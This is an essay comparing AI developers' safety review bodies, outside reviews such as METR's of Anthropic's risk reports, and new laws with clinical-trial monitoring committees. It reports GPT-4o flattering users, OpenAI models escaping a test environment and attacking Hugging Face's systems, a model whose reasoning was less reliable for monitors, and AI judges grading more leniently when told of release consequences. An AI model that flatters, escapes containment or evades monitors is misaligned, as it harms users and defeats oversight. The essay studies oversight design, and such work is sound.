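Anthropic must commission an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version is significantly redacted. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably because of automated research. Redactions are significant if they prevent readers from meaningfully judging whether they agree with the report's conclusions.

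Anthropic itself judges whether a model is highly capable, so it has some control over when the requirement applies. It has less control over the other condition, because the board or the trust can also declare the redactions significant. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request a review of any risk report, even if neither condition holds. The company must then carry out the review, which can be private.

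Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the trust must approve them. The FDA has no such veto over the members of data monitoring committees, but the trust, unlike a regulator, is part of the company's own governance. Reviewing organisations, individual reviewers and the reviewers' superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

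Anthropic also wants to avoid teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI developers continuing to work with them. This addresses the problem of experts who hope for another appointment, which the FDA's rules on monitoring committees largely don't cover. The policy doesn't mention former employees or past consultants, although its general ban on conflicts of interest might exclude them.

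Anthropic may withhold parts of the report from reviewers only where it must to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. But it can divide the report among several reviewers, in which case each might see only part of the argument. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and the company asks for public comments within 30 days.

By that time the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report. The reviewers therefore resemble Duke's team in the RECORD trial, which checked judgements that others had already made, more than they resemble a monitoring committee. Anthropic also guarantees them less material than Duke had. It promises them the report and expects to spend some time answering questions, but makes no general promise to hand over the underlying test records. The dispute over FOURIER showed that it can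 matter a great deal whether reviewers see a summary or the full file.

The reviewers have much more freedom to publish than a monitoring committee does. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise write what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic may redact the public version for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from spreading. It must disclose that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason. The reviewers also assess whether the redactions were reasonable.

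Employees provide another check on redactions, since at least 200 of them receive the full report and could object if the public version misled readers. Until July the company had to share the full report with all staff who had regular security clearance. It narrowed the group because some information was too sensitive to share so widely.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, but not on whether its decisions were right, which is much harder to establish. Anthropic's own review after the policy's first year found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests hadn't used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought both lapses posed minimal risk. The delay was easier to spot, but weak tests are potentially far more serious because they can make a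 dangerous model look safe.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, which he runs, has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to that of employees. If these evaluators can see test results as they arrive, they will be closer to a monitoring committee than reviewers who receive a finished report are.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

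The other large developers' 2025 frameworks also left the decision to insiders. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* required a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, for any model that had reached one of the framework's thresholds. An internal governance body had to find the safety case adequate before general release. The February 2025 version had named three internal councils that might review the company's response when a model reached a threshold, including one for the safety of highly capable AI. An internal body that must approve a release has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, but its members still work for the company.

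Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gave the final decision to the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates. They received a recommendation and the results of tests run before and after the company added safeguards, and had to judge whether the benefits outweighed the remaining risk. Microsoft's internal auditors and board oversaw the process as they do other parts of the business.

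Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), reviewers from several disciplines examined the remaining risks. A leadership team could then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) assigned particular risks to individual employees instead of a standing committee.

The table compares these bodies with a monitoring committee:

| Body | Members, and who chooses them | What they see, and when | Power | What becomes public |
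|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial monitoring committee | Outside experts, usually chosen by the sponsor | Results by treatment group, during the trial | Advises | Often a recommendation to stop, seldom more |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders, chosen by the chief executive or a delegate | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, before release | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold; advises on release | Test results and reasons for release, sometimes redacted |
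| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Members of the board | Company processes and any reports it requests | Reviews decisions, which the board can reverse | No commitment in the framework |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company executives and staff | Risk report and comments, every three to six months | Decide | Risk report, with redactions |
| Anthropic's board and trust | Directors, most of them elected by the trust, and outside trustees | Risk report, usually after the decision | Approve if marginal risk plays a major role; the trust can demand outside review | The trust's annual commentary |
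| Anthropic's outside reviewers | Outside experts, chosen by Anthropic with the trust's approval | Nearly complete risk report, after executive approval | Comment | Their written review, unless the trust requests a private one |
| Decision-makers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta (2025) | Company staff and executives | Test results and the case for release, before release | Decide | Selected results |

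In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the best framework lacked many measures that competitors had already adopted.

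Independent oversight is part of governance, one of the four areas scored. The others are identifying, analysing and reducing risks. The total score is therefore a poor guide to independence, because a company could raise it by setting a numerical limit on acceptable risk without giving outsiders any part in the decision. The scores also measure what companies had put in writing, and their practices may be better or worse. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, after the scoring.

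### What laws and public commitments require

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes furthest towards independent testing. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to assign oversight of the most serious risks to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body. They also agree to use qualified independent evaluators alongside their own, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find suitable evaluators after an early search.

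The second exception could be important. Qualified monitoring committee members are scarce even after half a century of practice, and far fewer people have tested whether an AI model can help build a weapon. A company that wanted to avoid outside evaluators would still have to show that it had looked for them.

Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send their risk assessments to the EU's AI Office and, where necessary, publish summaries, so the regulator can read more than the public can, as the FDA can in a drug trial. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission gained the power to inspect models and fine their providers in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

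California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes their internal governance and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The act doesn't require them to use outside evaluators, so a company could comply by accurately reporting that its own staff had done all the work.

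Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. These requirements would help settle a later dispute like the one over PLATO, where outsiders need to know what the original decision-makers saw. They are less useful while a company is still deciding whether to release a model.

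OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. The company says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

In the United States, the broadest commitment to outside checks is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

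- controls inside the company that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The fourth layer improves on a system in which outside criticism goes only to the chief executive. But an auditor who confirms that the controls work does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release. An auditor's job is closer to that of a site monitor in a drug trial, who checks the hospitals' records, than to that of the data monitoring committee.

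The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly. A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and perhaps new legislation, but the accord imposes no fines.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six companies in the accord have agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls, which the auditors are likely to apply, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

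## What AI developers' review bodies and outside reviewers have decided

The standards that outside auditors are to apply from 2027 don't exist yet. For now, the best evidence of how AI developers review their own models comes from a few decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic have described in public. Like the case histories of drug trials, these decisions are not a representative sample, and the company that made the decision usually wrote the account.

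### GPT-4o: uneasy testers and satisfied users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or planning something impulsive. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

Before the release, the model had scored well on automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery, so the testers had no score to weigh against the good results. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. It later called that the wrong decision but didn't say who had made it. The Safety Advisory Group may not have been involved, because flattery is not one of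 the three dangers covered by the Preparedness Framework.

The usage data were also a poor test for this fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and thought this had helped to make it too agreeable. Flattery will rarely lower a model's score in a trial that measures whether people like it. The drugs in CAST similarly looked good because they suppressed the irregular heartbeats that doctors were watching.

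OpenAI promised to block future releases over doubts about a model's behaviour, even when the usage data look good. We can't tell from one failure whether this is a good rule. If testers feel uneasy about half of all updates and nearly all of those updates are harmless, the rule would delay many improvements. OpenAI could test the rule by recording testers' doubts before each release and comparing them with users' later complaints.

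### Astra: four weeks from the first warning to release

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI faced a more serious decision, this time with a written threshold. It had also just been publicly embarrassed because other OpenAI models had escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models.

In early August, internal tests and expert assessments suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, was much better at hacking than its predecessors. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general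 goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and announced this the next day, after telling the news site Axios.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a longer, two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success) on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety.

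| Decision | When OpenAI made it | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Treat Astra as possibly Critical and pause some internal work | 6–7 August | 7 August |
| Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks | After the Hugging Face break-in; exact dates not given | 18 August |
| Hold the largest planned run | By 18 August | 18 August |
| Restart the large run it had paused | 28 August | 1 September |
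| Classify Astra as Critical and judge its safeguards sufficient for release | By 1 September | 1 September |
| Release Astra | 3 September | 3 September |

By 1 September the evidence of Astra's abilities was much stronger. In expert-led tests, it had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. As evidence for the safeguards, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

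These figures show that Astra was better protected than Sol, but Astra was also more dangerous, so better protection was not necessarily enough. OpenAI's announcements gave no minimum refusal rate for release. The company had set the threshold for calling Astra Critical before testing it, but it was still setting the safety requirements for restarting the large run after pausing it.

OpenAI did disclose one unwelcome finding in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release: Astra's written reasoning was a less reliable guide for monitors than Sol's, although Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall.

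OpenAI did not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee in any of its four announcements between 7 August and 3 September. It may well have followed the framework's procedure, but readers can't tell from the announcements whether the advisory group recommended release, asked for more time or was overruled, or whether the board's committee reviewed the decision.

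It is also unclear how much the framework contributed to the slowdown. Fortune reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level. But OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically, then in September described the two-week pause as following that incident. If the break-in caused the pause, the episode is weaker evidence that a threshold written in advance can restrain a company. Pfizer stopped its torcetrapib trial quickly with the expensive example of Vioxx in mind, and OpenAI may likewise have been more cautious than it would be in a year without such an incident.

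The steps of 7 August are better evidence for the framework, because OpenAI explicitly tied them to the Critical threshold. The company acted when it could not rule out the danger, but waited for stronger evidence before declaring that Astra had reached the threshold. Trials with a lower threshold for harm than for benefit work in much the same way. The precautions also took substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it was monitoring.

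OpenAI also avoided one of the HA-1A sponsor's mistakes by judging Astra against the framework's existing definition of Critical, instead of changing the definition after seeing the results. It did so even though it was already planning to replace the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

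OpenAI reportedly disbanded its Preparedness team about a week before the first warning about Astra, though the company denies this. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams took over the team's work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

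The two accounts differ largely on whether specialists spread across the company, with one person in charge of them, still count as a team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that nobody disputes the new division of responsibilities, and that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. TNW also admits that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its article. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to narrower work on AI systems that improve themselves.

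There is a reasonable case for the new arrangement, because specialists who work beside the engineers may notice problems sooner, and their warnings may be harder to ignore than those from a distant department. But someone who both helps build a model and assesses its dangers is in a similar position to the statistician in the t-PA stroke trial, who helped run the study while preparing its interim reports. There may also be no single group with the whole picture. Jain's oversight could reduce both problems, depending on how much control she has over the specialists' work and careers.

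The Astra finding shows that someone was still collecting evidence after the reorganisation and that management acted on it. OpenAI has not said who prepared it, so the case doesn't show whether the old team would have done the job better.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

At Anthropic, more is known about what outsiders thought. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, has repeatedly reviewed the company's reports on its models' risks:

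| METR's review | What METR could see | Its verdict on the risk | Its main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, an internal critique, some test data, written answers and one staff interview | Low | The tests might miss hidden misalignment |
| March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Full report, an internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions | Very low but not negligible | Weak evidence on the model's limits and on what the tests would catch |
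| May 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | The risk report and additional private material | Very low | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| October 2026: misalignment in high-stakes settings | The internal risk report only | Probably low | The report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November 2026: automated AI research | Private report and extensive internal data | Low | The models might already have crossed an early warning threshold |

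Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Sabotage means that a misaligned model, acting on its own, takes harmful actions that contribute to a later catastrophe.

The first review was a trial run for both Anthropic and METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic supplied a draft on 20 August and then responded to a checklist of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. One concerned whether training had rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Such training can teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning, which makes the reasoning less useful as evidence of what the model is doing.

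Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. This is probably the best example of what an outside reviewer can add, because METR's question exposed a mistake that Anthropic's staff had missed. Reviewers who couldn't ask for more than the finished report might have accepted the original claim.

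METR had less success checking the other answers. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's responses, and Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account didn't differ substantially from the company's. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power the company had used to train the newer models.

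Anthropic's revisions removed many of METR's objections, reducing the issues listed in METR's review from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, largely agreed with METR and with a parallel internal review, though they did not endorse every concern. They also said the exercise had led to changes in how the company trains its models.

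METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, the one it received in February and the revised one of 3 March. It published both reviews because readers who see only the final one can't tell how weak the first draft was. The revisions removed two significant and six minor issues, which is good if the report itself improved. METR recommends the earlier review.

### Sixteen employees and their second thoughts

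In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting arguments weak. METR was unsure about Anthropic's claim that the model could not hide misaligned aims from the company's tests, partly because a model may recognise when someone is testing it. It also thought Anthropic's report contained very little evidence on the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

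The main evidence on those limits was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that three had initially called this likely and two had thought it already possible, and that all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

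METR mentions follow-up only with employees who had given the worrying answer. If Anthropic did not also question the other 11, the procedure had the same flaw as an adjudication committee that reviews only the heart attacks hospitals report. It could remove false alarms but could not find warnings that employees had failed to give. The final count of zero would then be poor evidence even if nobody felt pressure.

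Another counting problem came up in May in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's February report. In summarising an internal survey on how people used the model, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In any case, METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR would probably have disagreed with the section's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, and it still thought the conclusion was inadequately supported after allowing for Anthropic's planned revisions.

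Both survey problems made the models look less capable, and so less dangerous, much as most of the misclassified deaths in the Anturane trial favoured the drug. Two examples are too few to establish a bias, and at least one error was in the opposite direction. Anthropic told METR privately that a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's skill.

METR still accepted the conclusion in both cases, partly because of evidence from outside the reports. Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability, and METR wrote in March that it would otherwise have been less confident. This reasoning is sensible for a model already in use, but it can't inform a decision about whether to release one, because the evidence is only available after release.

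### Agreement on changing grounds

Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report appeared that autumn. For one of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report to work from. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but did not change their conclusions.

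In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much greater access. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is more like a dispute over whether a patient had a heart attack than one over whether to stop a trial, because both sides agreed that the immediate danger was low, but an insider and an outsider could classify the same evidence differently.

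METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all five reviews. Those conclusions may have been right, but the reviews are little guide to what would happen if METR thought a model too dangerous to use. Drug companies' good record of accepting their monitoring committees' advice has the same limitation. METR has at least criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, including when the company could have blocked publication.

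The reviewers' reasons for agreeing matter more than how often they agreed. A reviewer who is reassured mainly by what a model can't do will lose that reassurance as models improve. METR's November finding suggests this may already be happening for research ability. The autumn reviews also appeared more than three months after the date of the models they assessed, too late to influence the original decisions about them.

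### What remains private

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes minutes of its internal safety reviews or a list of recommendations that management rejected. If OpenAI's advisory group had asked for a longer hold on Astra's training and the chief executive had refused, OpenAI could have published exactly the same announcements without disclosing the disagreement.

Outside reviewers have not been entirely free to publish either. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's reviews of March and October 2026, but didn't. In March it required only that METR reword one minor point that revealed too much about how Opus 4.6 was trained. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. But the companies covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve its publication.

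Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The company wants outsiders to examine evidence it can't publish, and to report their conclusions. METR did its October review under the older terms because it had agreed to that review before the announcement.

In the first assessment under the new access, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was allowed to say so and to list, in general terms, what it could and couldn't discuss. Redactions had mattered much less in March, when the public report on Opus 4.6 was missing five passages and METR thought the withheld information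 had little influence on its conclusions.

Greater access can therefore make a reviewer's judgement better informed but harder for anyone else to check. This is a bigger problem when experts don't agree on how to interpret the evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgements, because there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A trial's interim tables need to stay secret only until the trial ends, but Anthropic has not said when, if ever, it could publish the information it redacted to avoid speeding up its rivals.

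## Whether monitoring committees and blinded grading would work inside AI developers

An AI developer could adopt either part of the trial system without the other. A committee that reviewed test results while a model was training would serve as the monitoring committee, and graders who didn't know which model they were judging would serve as the adjudicators. Blinded grading would probably be easier to introduce, because it changes how a developer scores its results but not who makes the decisions.

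### Interim review during training

In one hypothetical design, the developer and about five outsiders agree on a charter before training begins. It lists the dangerous capability tests, the threshold for each, and when the committee will meet, for example after each 25% of the planned computing. For each meeting, the developer saves a copy of the model (a checkpoint). Analysts who don't work on training run the tests on that copy and send the committee the scores, the transcripts and a description of the safeguards. The committee can recommend continuing, continuing under tighter security, or pausing. The chief executive decides, but must give the board written reasons for rejecting a recommendation.

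Reviewing only finished models would be simpler, but by then employees may have used the model for weeks, and thieves may have stolen it.

As an illustration, suppose the charter sets a threshold of 20% on a set of 200 dangerous tasks, and a checkpoint completes 30 of them. That is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 10.7% to 20.6%. The score is below the threshold, but the interval includes it, so the decision depends on who has to prove their case:

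| Tasks completed, out of 200 | Rule 1: pause only if the rate is clearly above 20% | Rule 2: continue only if the rate is clearly below 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 28 or fewer | Continue | Continue |
| 29 to 51 | Continue | Pause |
| 52 or more | Pause | Pause |

With 30 successes, training continues under the first rule and pauses under the second. The first rule gives weak protection, because a model with a true success rate of 25% would trigger a pause only about 40% of the time. Under the second rule, a model with a true rate of exactly 20% would avoid a pause just under 2% of the time. But a model with a true rate of 15% would trigger a pause about 61% of the time, and executives who saw many unnecessary pauses might start to ignore the committee.

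The second rule would stop training unless evidence of safety appeared. This is stricter than the harm boundaries in drug trials, which let a trial continue unless evidence of harm appears. The stricter rule is easier to justify when the developer can resume from a saved copy of the model, although idle computers are expensive and rivals may not wait.

Developers can also avoid much of this dilemma by testing more, since a second test needs no new patients. If the checkpoint completed 120 of 800 tasks, again 15%, the interval would be 12.7% to 17.6%, and training could continue under either rule.

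The extra tasks have to be different from the first ones. If the original 200 were 50 tasks in four versions each, and all four versions always succeeded or failed together, the true interval would be about twice as wide. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 90 customer-service tasks 24 times each and based the margins of error on the 90 tasks, not the 2,160 runs. A developer that counted every run as a separate test would report margins of error that were too small.

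The charter would also need to limit retesting. If a paused model with a true rate of 20% could attempt up to five fresh sets of 200 tasks, its chance of passing at least once would be about 9%. Each extra attempt should therefore have to meet a stricter standard, as repeated interim analyses do in a trial.

### Grading without knowing the model

Each of the 30 successes is a grader's judgement. If a grader changed two of them to failures, the total would be 28, and training would continue even under the stricter rule. This could happen without dishonesty, because many answers to dangerous questions are only partly right, and an employee who has worked for months towards a release may be quicker to notice what a borderline answer leaves out.

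To blind the graders, someone outside the training team would strip each transcript of the model's name, the date, any automated score and any sign of which safeguards were on. That person would also have to mix in transcripts from older models, because graders who saw transcripts from only one model would know it was the new one. Two graders would judge each transcript separately, and a third would settle disagreements. Each grader would also guess which model wrote the transcript, to test the blinding. No grader should own shares in the developer or know how many successes would trigger a pause.

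Some clues that could unblind graders are hard to remove. A standard refusal message shows that a safeguard intervened, much as a note about breathlessness could suggest that a patient was taking ticagrelor. Software could count the refusals, and people could judge how useful the remaining answers would be to an attacker.

Recent studies show how often human graders of AI transcripts agree. Im and a colleague separately labelled 120 of the customer-service conversations without knowing the model, the safeguards or any automated verdict. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 paid annotators looked for persuasion, deception and coercion in conversations between AI agents, and two people rated 53 of the transcripts. In *Four Bridges* (2026), three people used a fixed rubric to classify deception in 24 runs of a game. The usual measure of agreement is kappa:

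κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The figure for *Four Bridges* is a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha.

| Study | What people judged | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im | Whether the agent handled the request correctly | 84% | 0.69 |
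| Im | Whether it was right to change the customer's records or leave them alone | 75% | 0.48 |
| Im | Whether it followed the company's policy | 74% | 0.31 |
| *Inter-Agent Influence* | Which kinds of influence were present | 68% | 0.27 |
| *Inter-Agent Influence* | Whether the automated scorer's findings were correct | 76% | 0.14 |
| *Four Bridges* | What kind of deception occurred | Not given | 0.71 |

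The raw figures are not much worse than in medicine, where the two committees in RECORD agreed on the cause of 79% of deaths. But disagreement does more harm in an AI test. Mistakes that affect a trial's two groups equally largely cancel out, whereas a test against a fixed threshold has no second group. If graders carelessly marked 5% of the 170 failures as successes, the count of successes would rise from 30 to about 38, and blinding would not prevent this. Developers would also have to check how strict their graders are, for example by including transcripts whose grades a panel of experts has already agreed on.

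Written definitions may help graders agree, but they don't eliminate disagreement. After their first round, Im's two graders met to agree on what counted as following the policy, then judged the conversations again. Their raw agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, remained low because both now answered "compliant" more often and so were more likely to agree by chance. They worked for the same organisation, and one was the study's author, so strangers might have agreed even less.

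Kappa can also be low because violations are rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares AI and human judgments of violations by coding agents. It reports kappas from 0.85 to slightly below zero and attributes the lowest largely to rarity. For example, if two graders each flag 2 of 100 transcripts, with no overlap, they agree on 96% of transcripts but kappa is about −0.02. In a safety test, kappa is the less misleading figure, because the graders did not agree on a single violation.

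### Automated graders

People are too slow to read every transcript, so developers often use AI models as judges. Im's main AI judge gave the same verdict twice on 98% of conversations, but it was much too lenient. By the human graders' standard, it wrongly passed about 40% of all conversations and wrongly failed about 2%. People had read 11 conversations in which the agent changed a customer's records against policy, and the judge passed at least 10 of them.

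The strongest judge that Im tried still passed 6 of the 11. When it was also given the policy, it caught all 11 but failed most of the conversations that people considered correct. A simple program that compared whether a change should have happened with whether one did also caught all 11, though it had the advantage that the benchmark already specified which tasks called for a change. Where developers can write such a rule, it may be safer than using a model as the judge.

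*OSReward* (2026) suggests one reason for the leniency. Among judges of agents that operate computers, wrong passes outnumbered wrong fails by three to one, or about two to one for the strongest judges. The judges relied much more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots. Adjudicators in a trial have a similar problem when they can see the hospital's diagnosis. As a similar remedy, the developer could give the judge the record of what the agent did without its closing claim of success.

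A lenient judge can make a model look safer or more dangerous, depending on the test. The model looks more dangerous if the judge accepts a failed cyberattack as a success, and safer if the judge accepts a harmful answer as harmless. Developers should therefore report both kinds of error for each test.

Telling an AI judge the consequences of its scores can also affect its grading. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, gave three AI judges the same 1,520 responses but varied one sentence about the consequences. When one judge read that high scores would lead to the tested model's release, the share of subtly harmful responses it flagged as unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%, the largest change in 72 comparisons. The researchers checked 4,560 written explanations and found no mention of the sentence. They count 58 of the 72 comparisons as lenient, but some of those showed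 no change, so the count overstates the pattern. Even so, developers can easily withhold this information, because a judge doesn't need to know what will happen to the model.

Hiding the model's name is less effective. AI judges tend to prefer their own answers, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that hiding the names removed only about 8% of this bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no such preference among blinded judges, but they were assessing lists of story requirements chosen from a shared pool, with no writing style to recognise. Labels reading "self" or "other" shifted these judges' scores, even when false.

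The two results are consistent if judges respond both to names and to a familiar way of writing. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that changing the wording of answers reduced the bias, but judges could still recognise their own answers by the opinions in them. Using a different model from the same company may not solve the problem, since judges favoured their own model family in research cited by *Who Judges Matters* (2026). A developer would do better to use other companies' models and have people check a sample of the verdicts.

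Graders, however accurate, can judge only the cases they are sent. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that its first search for incidents in its test transcripts had missed some files, one of which contained another incident. AI developers have an advantage over hospitals here because they can store a complete record of each test. The search should cover all these records, including those that automated scoring marked as harmless.

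### What others have proposed

Most existing proposals are closer to auditing than to interim review. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends a team inside the company that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. The team would check whether the company's risk management works and give whistleblowers someone to contact. Schuett concedes that such a team slows work down, that management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors recognising bad practice. Few developers had committed to one by 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a version of the scoring exercise described earlier, gave seven of 12 companies zero for internal audit.

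In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that outside auditors should examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

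An auditor of this kind could check whether a monitoring committee had received the right data and followed its charter. The committee would still be needed to decide what a worrying score means for a model in training.

*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, includes a table that lists data and safety monitoring boards among the independent bodies in drug development and gives the AI equivalent as "Not a standard". It does not explain how an AI version would work.

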